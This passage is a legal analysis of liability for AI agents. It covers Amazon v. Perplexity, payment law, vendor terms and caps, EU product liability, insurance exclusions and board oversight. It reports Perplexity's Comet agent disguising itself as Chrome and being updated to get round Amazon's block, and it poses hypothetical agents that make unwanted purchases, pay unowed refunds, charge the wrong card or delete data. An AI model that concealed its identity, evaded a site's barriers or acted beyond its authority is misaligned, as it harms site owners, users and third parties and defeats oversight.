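A company can also deploy an agent on a website when the account holder has agreed but the website's owner objects. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is a dispute of this kind over the Comet browser's shopping assistant.

In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) said it had found Perplexity's Comet agent in its store in August 2025, disguised as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon said it had told Perplexity that agents had to act openly, and had put up a technical barrier when Perplexity refused. It alleged that Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours that got round the barrier. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity had declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

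Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. To win under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its servers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage. Amazon's complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), compared Perplexity's shopping assistant to a burglar, with code "rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that Amazon did not believe in a customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf", CX Dive reported.

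The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). She relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, Power Ventures kept collecting data from Facebook accounts with the users' consent after Facebook told it to stop, and the court found that it had broken the federal act.

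Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during the appeal. Perplexity argued that when someone uses Comet to visit Amazon, the visitor is the user, not Perplexity, just as Apple is not the visitor when someone uses Safari. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that the company also said Amazon had shown no lost sales or unhappy customers from eight months of Comet's operation. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers actively directed the assistant inside password-protected pages.

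On 4 August the Ninth Circuit accepted most of Perplexity's argument. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that sending instructions to an assistant on the user's computer did not amount to entering Amazon's system. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to persons and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief in the case, notes that questions about the AI's "intent" were therefore irrelevant. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, by which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity to get in.

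If the user is the one who accesses the website, the website may have a claim against the user. McCarthy (2026) welcomes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but in comments added to the post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where it leaves Perplexity's users. Websites can still restrict agents in their terms of service, so a company that sends an agent to a supplier's website could breach a contract even without breaking the anti-hacking law. Vendors could also be liable, because the court left open other claims against Perplexity, including tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as negligence or trespass). Goldman points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several grounds against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats.

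Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents, according to MLex (2026). A software trade association backed the request. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the association complained in its brief of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The court refused the request on 10 September.

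Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is right, it could weaken a ruling that depended on which computers contacted which. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's personal assistant, with a message that access by an unauthorised agent breaches conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the assistant can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

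### Purchases that the consumer did not want

Vogel recounts that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find available dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee. Payment law protects consumers against thieves and fraudsters, and it fits poorly with an assistant that the consumer chose to use.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and bank transfers. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days loses at most $50. But a transfer counts as unauthorised only if another person made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. Under the official commentary on the regulations, a cardholder who lends a card to a relative or colleague is fully liable for what that person spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until the cardholder tells the bank that the person may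 no longer use the card.

A consumer whose agent was supposed to compare sofas but bought one may struggle to recover the money. If the agent is treated as a tool, the bank can argue that the consumer made the payment. If the agent's vendor is treated as having made it, the bank can argue that the consumer gave the vendor access. Credit card law limits liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a purchase does not count as unauthorised if the buyer had apparent authority, and a shop that receives valid card details from the customer's own account has little reason to doubt that authority. The consumer can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed, but this may not help if the shop delivered the sofa the agent ordered.

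Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and can usually make the payer bear no more than £35 of the loss. The burden of proof is on the bank, and a record that somebody used the right card details is not necessarily enough. A consumer who approved the sofa payment in their banking app would lose a claim for a refund. One whose agent used stored details could argue that they had never consented to this purchase. The bank might answer that they had consented in advance, or that giving their security details to an agent was grossly negligent, which would remove the £35 limit.

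A British consumer can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they may not need to argue with the bank. They may have to pay to send the sofa back. The right does not cover restaurant bookings for a particular date, so it would not have helped Yeh. American federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, and shoppers there depend largely on the shop's returns policy.

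An attacker might also trick the agent into paying. In Britain, banks must reimburse many people who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The scheme was designed for deceived people, however, and does not cover card payments. In the United States, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief makes it using a consumer's card details obtained by fraud. If the thief instead gets the agent to send the money, the bank can argue that the payment came from the consumer's own tool.

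Some financial companies want to keep out agents they have not approved. Vogel reports that the broker Schwab is blocking unauthorised agents, and that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, has said his bank will not let in unvetted outside ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, objects that customers shared their data willingly.

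## What responsibility do vendors keep under their terms of service?

A retailer that has paid for its agent's mistake may try to recover the money from the vendor, but standard business terms make that difficult. They leave the customer responsible for nearly everything an agent does, and they usually include a liability cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other. The vendor's main promise is an indemnity, which covers the customer's costs if an outsider brings certain kinds of claims. For AI products, these are usually claims over copyright and other intellectual property.

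### What the customer agrees to

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, updated its *Service terms* (2026) on 13 November. Under their section on OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, and related features, the customer decides what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and is responsible for what it does on their behalf. The customer must also set suitable limits, review the agent's actions and monitor the accounts it pays from. If a payment goes wrong, OpenAI expects the customer to raise the error with the bank or payment provider.

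Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its Claude models, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also judge whether the model's output suits its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions" as well as for what they type.

Microsoft's *Product Terms* make customers responsible for the design, development and use of any agent they create, even if they started from a Microsoft template. Its *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that on 15 November the company clarified its AI terms concerning output and third-party examples.

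Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* covers the coding agent Cursor, which Anysphere now calls Grok Build. The product may include a feature that runs code without anyone reviewing it first. A customer who turns this feature on accepts "all risks" of the code that runs, including outages and lost data.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anysphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | Service terms of 13 November 2026; Services Agreement of May 2025 | As published on 23 November 2026 | As published on 24 August 2026 | As published on 12 November 2026 |
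| **Agent's actions** | Customer responsible | Customer responsible for all account activity | Customer responsible for agents it creates | Customer solely responsible for code run without review |
| **Warranty** | Service matches its documentation | None on performance | In a separate licensing agreement | Service substantially matches its documentation |
| **Liability cap** | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | In a separate licensing agreement | 12 months' fees |
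| **Indemnity for customer** | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims over output, on conditions | Intellectual property claims |
| **Human review** | Customer must review actions and set limits | Customer must decide where it is needed | Customer must design for safe failure | Customer must provide safeguards, testing and monitoring for code run without review |

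OpenAI's warranty and liability cap are in a separate Services Agreement. A later version took effect on 1 January 2026 with the same exceptions to the cap, as shown in *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

The indemnities would help a retailer whose agent copied somebody's photographs into an advert, but they would not cover a claim from the stranger whose card the refund agent wrongly charged, because that claim is not about intellectual property.

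Customers also give indemnities, some of them broader than the vendors'. OpenAI's Services Agreement requires customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they build on its models. If the stranger sued OpenAI as well as the retailer, the retailer might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, and the cap would not limit the amount. Microsoft requires a similar uncapped indemnity for uses in which a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. This indemnity applies even if the claimant argues that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

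### How much of a $900,000 loss comes back

Suppose the retailer pays a vendor $2,000 a month for the refund agent on its American website. After a faulty update, the agent pays out $900,000 in refunds that nobody was owed. If the terms cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, the retailer can recover at most $24,000 (12 × $2,000), or about 2.7% of the loss. A retailer that had signed up three months earlier could recover at most $6,000.

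Some terms limit the vendor's liability even further. On 1 September, the click-through terms for Cursor users without a business agreement capped it at six months' fees or $100, whichever was greater (Anysphere's *Terms of Service*), which would be $12,000 in this example. For beta or preview features, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, while OpenAI and Anysphere accept none. A company that gives a preview feature access to its payment system therefore takes on almost all the risk.

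The retailer would have to establish a claim before it could recover even the $24,000. Anthropic supplies its service "as is", with no promise that it is accurate or free of errors, so the retailer could not easily show that a bad refund broke the contract. OpenAI and Anysphere promise that their products will match the documentation. If that documentation described a spending cap that blocks payments over $200, and the cap failed, the retailer would have a good argument. Its argument would be much weaker if it had only told the model in ordinary English not to exceed $200.

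All three vendors also exclude indirect losses, such as the profit a retailer misses while its website is down. The mistaken refunds might count as a direct loss, but if $300,000 of the $900,000 were lost sales, the retailer probably could not claim that part.

Several exceptions could raise the retailer's recovery above $24,000:

- **Gross negligence or wilful misconduct.** OpenAI and Anysphere both lift the cap for these. Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake. In Texas, whose law governs Anysphere's agreement, it generally requires actual awareness of an extreme risk. The retailer would need evidence about the vendor's staff, for instance emails showing that they knew the update broke spending limits and released it anyway.
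- **Indemnified claims.** These fall outside the cap at OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere. If the $900,000 were a copyright award against the retailer, the vendor might have to pay all of it, unless the retailer had switched off safety filters or broken another condition.
- **Negotiated terms.** In a conflict, Anysphere's order form takes priority over its standard agreement, so a customer could write a higher cap into the form. A customer paying $2,000 a month has little bargaining power to get one.

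The exceptions do not always cover the loss a customer cares about. Anysphere excludes liability for lost data "whether direct or indirect", and its exception for gross negligence applies only to the cap. If Cursor deleted the retailer's order database, proving gross negligence might remove the $24,000 limit and still leave the retailer with nothing for the data. Anysphere also makes customers responsible for their own backups. Similarly, a breach of OpenAI's security commitments allows the customer to claim indirect losses under its agreement but does not remove the cap.

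There is a reasonable argument for low liability caps. A vendor that charges $2,000 a month cannot know whether the customer will let the agent answer emails or move millions of dollars. The retailer does know, and it could have prevented most of the loss by limiting its payment key. If vendors had to cover every such loss, they would charge careful customers more to cover losses caused by careless ones.

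But the retailer cannot test a vendor's updates before release. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an update will cause the same $900,000 loss at each of 1,000 customers, and that $10 million of extra testing would prevent it. The customers' expected loss is $90 million, so the testing is worth the cost. But the vendor's expected liability under the contracts is only $2.4 million, which gives it little reason to pay for the testing, though it might still do so to protect its reputation.

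### Where the contract stops

The stranger never agreed to the vendor's liability cap, so a court that found the vendor negligent could order it to pay the stranger's whole loss. If the stranger sues only the retailer, the retailer must pay in full, and the cap limits what it can recover from the vendor. English law lets a defendant claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, but the contract between them can limit that right.

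A contract cannot shift a regulator's sanction to the vendor either. A fined retailer could ask the vendor to reimburse it, but the cap would apply, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce promises to cover another company's penalty.

Consumers have more protection than businesses against vendors' terms. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and a trader cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. EU law also prevents businesses from enforcing unfair standard terms against consumers. A consumer whose personal agent empties their savings account could therefore challenge a clause that made them responsible for everything the agent did, although a court might well think it fair to expect some supervision.

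Businesses can challenge a cap too, with less chance of success. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, English courts can reject an unreasonable cap in a company's standard terms. St Albans council won such a challenge in the 1990s against the computer company ICL. An error in ICL's software had overstated the number of taxpayers, so the council set its local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract limited its liability to £100,000, but the court found this unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld the limits in a software contract because two experienced companies had negotiated it.

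The St Albans decision may be of little use to a London retailer that buys from Anthropic. Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with British customers, and an arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes, so the retailer could not simply rely on the British Act. California law governs the contracts with American customers, and it does not let a company exempt itself from liability for fraud or wilful injury. California's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule also invalidates limits on damages for such conduct, but that companies can still limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract.

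### Product liability in the European Union

The biggest legal change for vendors is the EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and imposes strict liability. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A model developer could therefore be liable for an agent that another company built on its model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Free and open-source software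 is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, whether it meets cybersecurity requirements and how its ability to learn affects its safety. The directive's introductory text adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor could not rely on a line in its terms telling users to supervise the agent if the agent was dangerous in ordinary use.

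The claimant may have no access to the agent's logs or test results, so the directive makes proof easier. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

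The directive covers software, but only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, or destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used even partly for work. If a personal agent is asked to remove duplicate photographs and deletes the whole family album, and no backup exists, the owner may be able to recover the cost of restoring the files. If an agent deletes the furniture retailer's order database, the retailer cannot use the directive, because it is a company and the data is commercial.

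The directive also excludes purely financial losses. The stranger whose card the refund agent charged would still have to prove negligence or find another claim, as would a shopper whose agent bought the wrong sofa. The directive will help most when agents control physical things, for example when an agent switches off a heating system during a frost.

Where the directive does apply, a contract clause that excludes or caps a vendor's liability has no effect against the injured person. Manufacturers keep some defences, such as the argument that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. Manufacturers cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from an update under their control or from their failure to supply a necessary security update.

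Member states have until 9 December to write these rules into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025, which left parliament less than a year to pass it. A directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, so an injured person in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the older national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person might also be able to claim compensation from the state. Agents already on the market stay under the old rules unless a later update changes them substantially.

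In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. This might have helped people with claims outside product liability, such as job applicants unfairly rejected by a screening tool. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof.

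### A vendor that makes the employer's decision

In the United States, a vendor may be directly liable to third parties if it takes over a decision that the law regulates. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that employers control their own hiring decisions.

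Workday was not the employer, but American discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on that basis. Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, as employers had traditionally done themselves, rather than only applying the employers' criteria mechanically. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. The judge distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a company that merely supplies a spreadsheet.

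She also considered a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. If vendors could never be agents, the statutes would not reach that vendor, and the employers using the tool would not have intended any discrimination. The surviving claims against Workday, however, alleged disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent. A practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

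In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join if they had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications during that period. In July 2025 the judge extended the action to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired. None of these rulings decided whether the tools discriminated, and Workday can ask the court to break up the collective action once more evidence is available.

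The theory depends on the wording of discrimination law, so it would not make a vendor liable for a mistaken refund. But it shows why a vendor should worry about how much of a decision it takes over, even if its contracts make customers responsible for the result. Employers can still be sued too, since an applicant can bring claims against both the employer and the vendor.

### Losses that insurers exclude

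A retailer that cannot recover its $900,000 from the vendor might claim on its insurance. Most older policies do not mention AI, which leaves room to argue that they cover it, but insurers have begun to exclude it explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. The broadest applies to general liability policies and removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation if they arise from generative AI.

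That exclusion would matter if an agent controlled a delivery robot that hit somebody. It would make little difference to the mistaken refunds, because general liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses. The retailer would have to look at its other policies. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, but nobody stole the money. Cyber insurance often requires a security breach or a system failure, and the agent used a valid key on a working system. A policy for professional errors might cover claims by customers or strangers, but probably not the retailer's own overpayments.

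Even that policy may exclude AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. Read literally, it could block a claim over a payment that a clerk approved if an AI agent had prepared the paperwork. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

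Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses the AI product, and the policy can pay for legal claims and damages only if the product later performs worse than expected. A chatbot that fell from 95% correct answers to 85% might qualify. Armilla said the policy could have covered Air Canada's loss in the Moffatt case if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. It would not have covered the loss if the chatbot had been equally unreliable from the start.

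## When do boards, executives and staff answer personally?

If neither the vendor nor an insurer covers the $900,000 in mistaken refunds, the furniture retailer bears the loss. Its shareholders may seek the money from the directors who gave the agent access to the payment system. They will seldom get it, because American courts generally require proof that the directors acted in bad faith. Senior managers at British banks face a stricter test. The clerk who pressed "approve" may be blamed whether or not they are legally liable.

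### The duty of oversight

If the retailer is a Delaware company, as most large American companies are, its directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. The stranger whose card the refund agent wrongly charged therefore cannot sue them for poor oversight. A shareholder can bring a derivative suit, which pursues the company's own claim against its directors, and any damages go to the company.

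Proving that directors were careless would usually not be enough, because most large Delaware companies have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith. Shareholders therefore rely on *In re Caremark*, a 1996 decision that treats a sufficiently serious failure of oversight as bad faith. Directors are liable if they made no effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had a system and consciously ignored the problems reported through it. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a claimant (quoted in *Duty of Oversight*, 2026).

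*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier to sue directors for failing to oversee a company's risks. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. It recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off over a third of its staff, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder alleged that inspections had found worsening problems for years, yet the board's minutes never mentioned them. Blue Bell answered that it had complied with food regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that Delaware's Supreme Court held that this did not show that the board itself had any system for monitoring food safety. Managers had reported to the board on "operational issues", but they chose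 whether to include food safety. The court found this inadequate for a risk so central to an ice cream company and let the suit go ahead.

The Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, applied this to Boeing in 2021. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. After the judge refused to dismiss the case, the parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety.

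That committee helped defeat the next lawsuit. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Shareholders sued again, and their complaint included 95 pages on the warnings the board had received. In August 2026 the same judge dismissed the claims. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Boeing also had procedures for telling directors about serious incidents, with a target of 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

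A warning counts as a "red flag" only if the directors saw it, it concerned something similar to what later went wrong, and it was so clear that ignoring it implied a conscious disregard of duty. The judge worried that a looser test would turn thorough reporting into evidence against the directors who had asked for it.

The test for personal liability is very lenient. Boeing's reports showed that workers kept wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that management's efforts had brought no meaningful improvement by 2023. The judge saw that managers were working on the problem and did not infer bad faith from their lack of success.

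Executives can be liable too. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that company officers owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders in that case alleged that David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's, had ignored sexual harassment across the company and taken part in it. The law firm Duane Morris explains that an officer's duty usually covers only their own area. At the furniture retailer, the head of technology, but not normally the head of marketing, would have to act on reports that agents were exceeding their limits and tell the board about any serious ones.

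The McDonald's shareholders still lost. In March 2023 the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the harassment. It then dismissed the claim against Fairhurst because the board could decide for itself whether to sue him.

### A board that lets agents into live systems

Suppose the retailer's board lets the refund agent make payments and coding agents change the live order database. A good record would start with a named executive responsible for agents. Every quarter, that executive would give the board a report listing the agents that can alter live systems or move money, their limits, the actions that need human approval, and any incidents or near misses. The board itself should decide what the report covers, since Blue Bell's directors got into trouble by leaving that choice to managers. If an agent took a serious unauthorised action, a designated director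 would be told within a day, even if it caused no loss.

The minutes matter as much as the reports. They might record that the directors asked in March why the refund agent's payment key had no cap, told the head of technology to add one, and checked in May that it was in place. An entry that reads only "management gave an update on AI" would be much less useful. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to keep this kind of record at the time. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* also recommends rehearsing AI incidents and setting criteria that a pilot project must meet before it goes live.

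Directors also have to read what they receive. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) discusses an Australian judgment about the casino company Star Entertainment. The court did not object to directors using AI to get through their board papers, but it criticised them for relying privately on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy. A board that knew about its agents only from another agent's summary would be in an awkward position.

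Even if the retailer's board had kept poor records, a shareholder would struggle to win. Before suing, the shareholder must either ask the board to bring the claim or show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, usually because they would face a substantial risk of liability themselves. The shareholder must show this with specific facts before getting access to the directors' emails, although Delaware law gives shareholders some access to board records.

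Another obstacle is that Delaware courts distinguish legal risk from business risk. Directors may not let the company break the law, but they have wide discretion over how much to spend on preventing ordinary losses. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The judge noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk. Mistaken refunds and a deleted order database look like business risks. The shareholder would have a better case if the agent had been unlawfully refusing refunds to customers and the directors had known and done nothing.

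Some claims get further. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let most of a case proceed against former directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company, about their oversight of its compliance with drug regulations. Teligent had gone bankrupt and the administrator sued on its behalf, so the suit did not need the old board's permission, as Mondaq explains. In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial, perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to do so, according to Shiman on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day.

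None of these cases concerned AI agents. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. But shareholders have begun to sue the boards of AI companies over training data. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability, describes a suit in April against the leaders of Adobe, which allegedly trained models on pirated books. Microsoft shareholders sued in June and Apple shareholders in August. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports a similar complaint of 11 November against 13 directors and officers of Google's parent company. That complaint also covers the collection of voiceprints.

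These shareholders allege that the directors knowingly adopted an unlawful strategy. If they can prove it, they avoid the argument about business risk. But courts are still working out when training on copyrighted work is illegal, so it is hard to show that a director knew the strategy was unlawful. This theory would be even harder to use after an agent's unauthorised action, because by definition nobody entitled to approve the action did. Shareholders would need evidence that the directors knew agents were breaking the law and let them continue.

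Directors' insurance often pays for settlements, as it did at Boeing, so policies that exclude AI-related claims could leave directors to pay settlements themselves. The D&O Diary's post on the Microsoft suit predicts that insurers will want such exclusions but will have trouble imposing them for now, because buyers can easily find another insurer.

### Named managers in British finance

Directors of a British company owe it reasonable care, skill and diligence, a stricter standard in practice than Delaware's. But shareholders need the court's permission to sue on the company's behalf, and few seek it.

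Most financial firms are also subject to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime makes this harder. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval for the job and has a statement of responsibilities that lists what they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally. It must show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach, but it does not have to show bad faith.

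The case most relevant to AI agents concerns TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but online banking, telephone banking and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took about eight months to resolve fully.

TSB had outsourced the platform to SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, and SABIS relied on its own suppliers. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), about two weeks before the move SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were outstanding, and one important supplier had not yet confirmed its readiness. Abarca then assured the board, in a single paragraph,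 that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board papers did not include SABIS's letter.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' safety, concluded that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter. Much of it consisted of expectations about what SABIS and its suppliers would do, rather than facts about what they had done. Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically, nor had he made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services moved earlier. Contracts that met the PRA's outsourcing rules did not excuse these failures, because senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

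The PRA set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of Abarca's annual income of £777,357, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. The Bank of England noted that regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

Abarca had a reasonable defence. He had played a key part in postponing the move once already, and had kept talking to SABIS up to the end. The outstanding tests finished on 17 April, the day he signed his assurance to the board. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. On those findings, an oversight claim in Delaware would very probably have failed. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

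Suppose a bank executive buys a refund agent from a vendor that builds on another company's model. The vendor is in SABIS's position, and the model's developer is one of the vendor's suppliers. If the vendor sends a letter saying it is confident the agent will respect payment limits, the executive should ask which tests it has run, with which version of the model, whether they included the bank's own payment system, and how the vendor checks the developer's claims. The executive should ask again after an incident or a major model update, and should include the vendor's caveats in anything they tell the board. Comparing the letter with the contract would also help, because the contract may promise much less.

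The amount of checking should depend on the risk. TSB was moving an entire bank, which called for more checking than an agent that drafts letters for staff to edit would. The law firm Macfarlanes pointed out that the PRA had criticised Abarca for his own assurance to the board, leaving open how far a senior manager would answer for a subordinate's mistakes.

### The person who clicked "approve"

If a clerk at the furniture retailer carelessly approves a payment from the wrong card and the retailer is vicariously liable, the clerk is liable too, because vicarious liability doesn't release the employee. The cardholder will normally sue the retailer, which has more money. In theory the retailer could then claim the money back from the clerk, though the clerk is more likely to be dismissed. In *Lister v. Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court let an employer's insurers recover damages from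 a lorry driver who had reversed into his own father. Insurers later agreed not to make such claims in ordinary cases.

Whether that would be fair depends on how much control the clerk had. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed or managed it.

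One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them leaves out the control room's designers and the managers who had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running.

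An approval gate can make a clerk look responsible for a mistake the clerk had no way to catch. If a refund agent sends 900 requests during a 7.5-hour shift, the clerk has 30 seconds for each. If the screen shows the amount and the customer's name but not whose card the agent will charge, the clerk could not spot a charge to the wrong card even with an hour per request. The log will still record that a human approved the payment.

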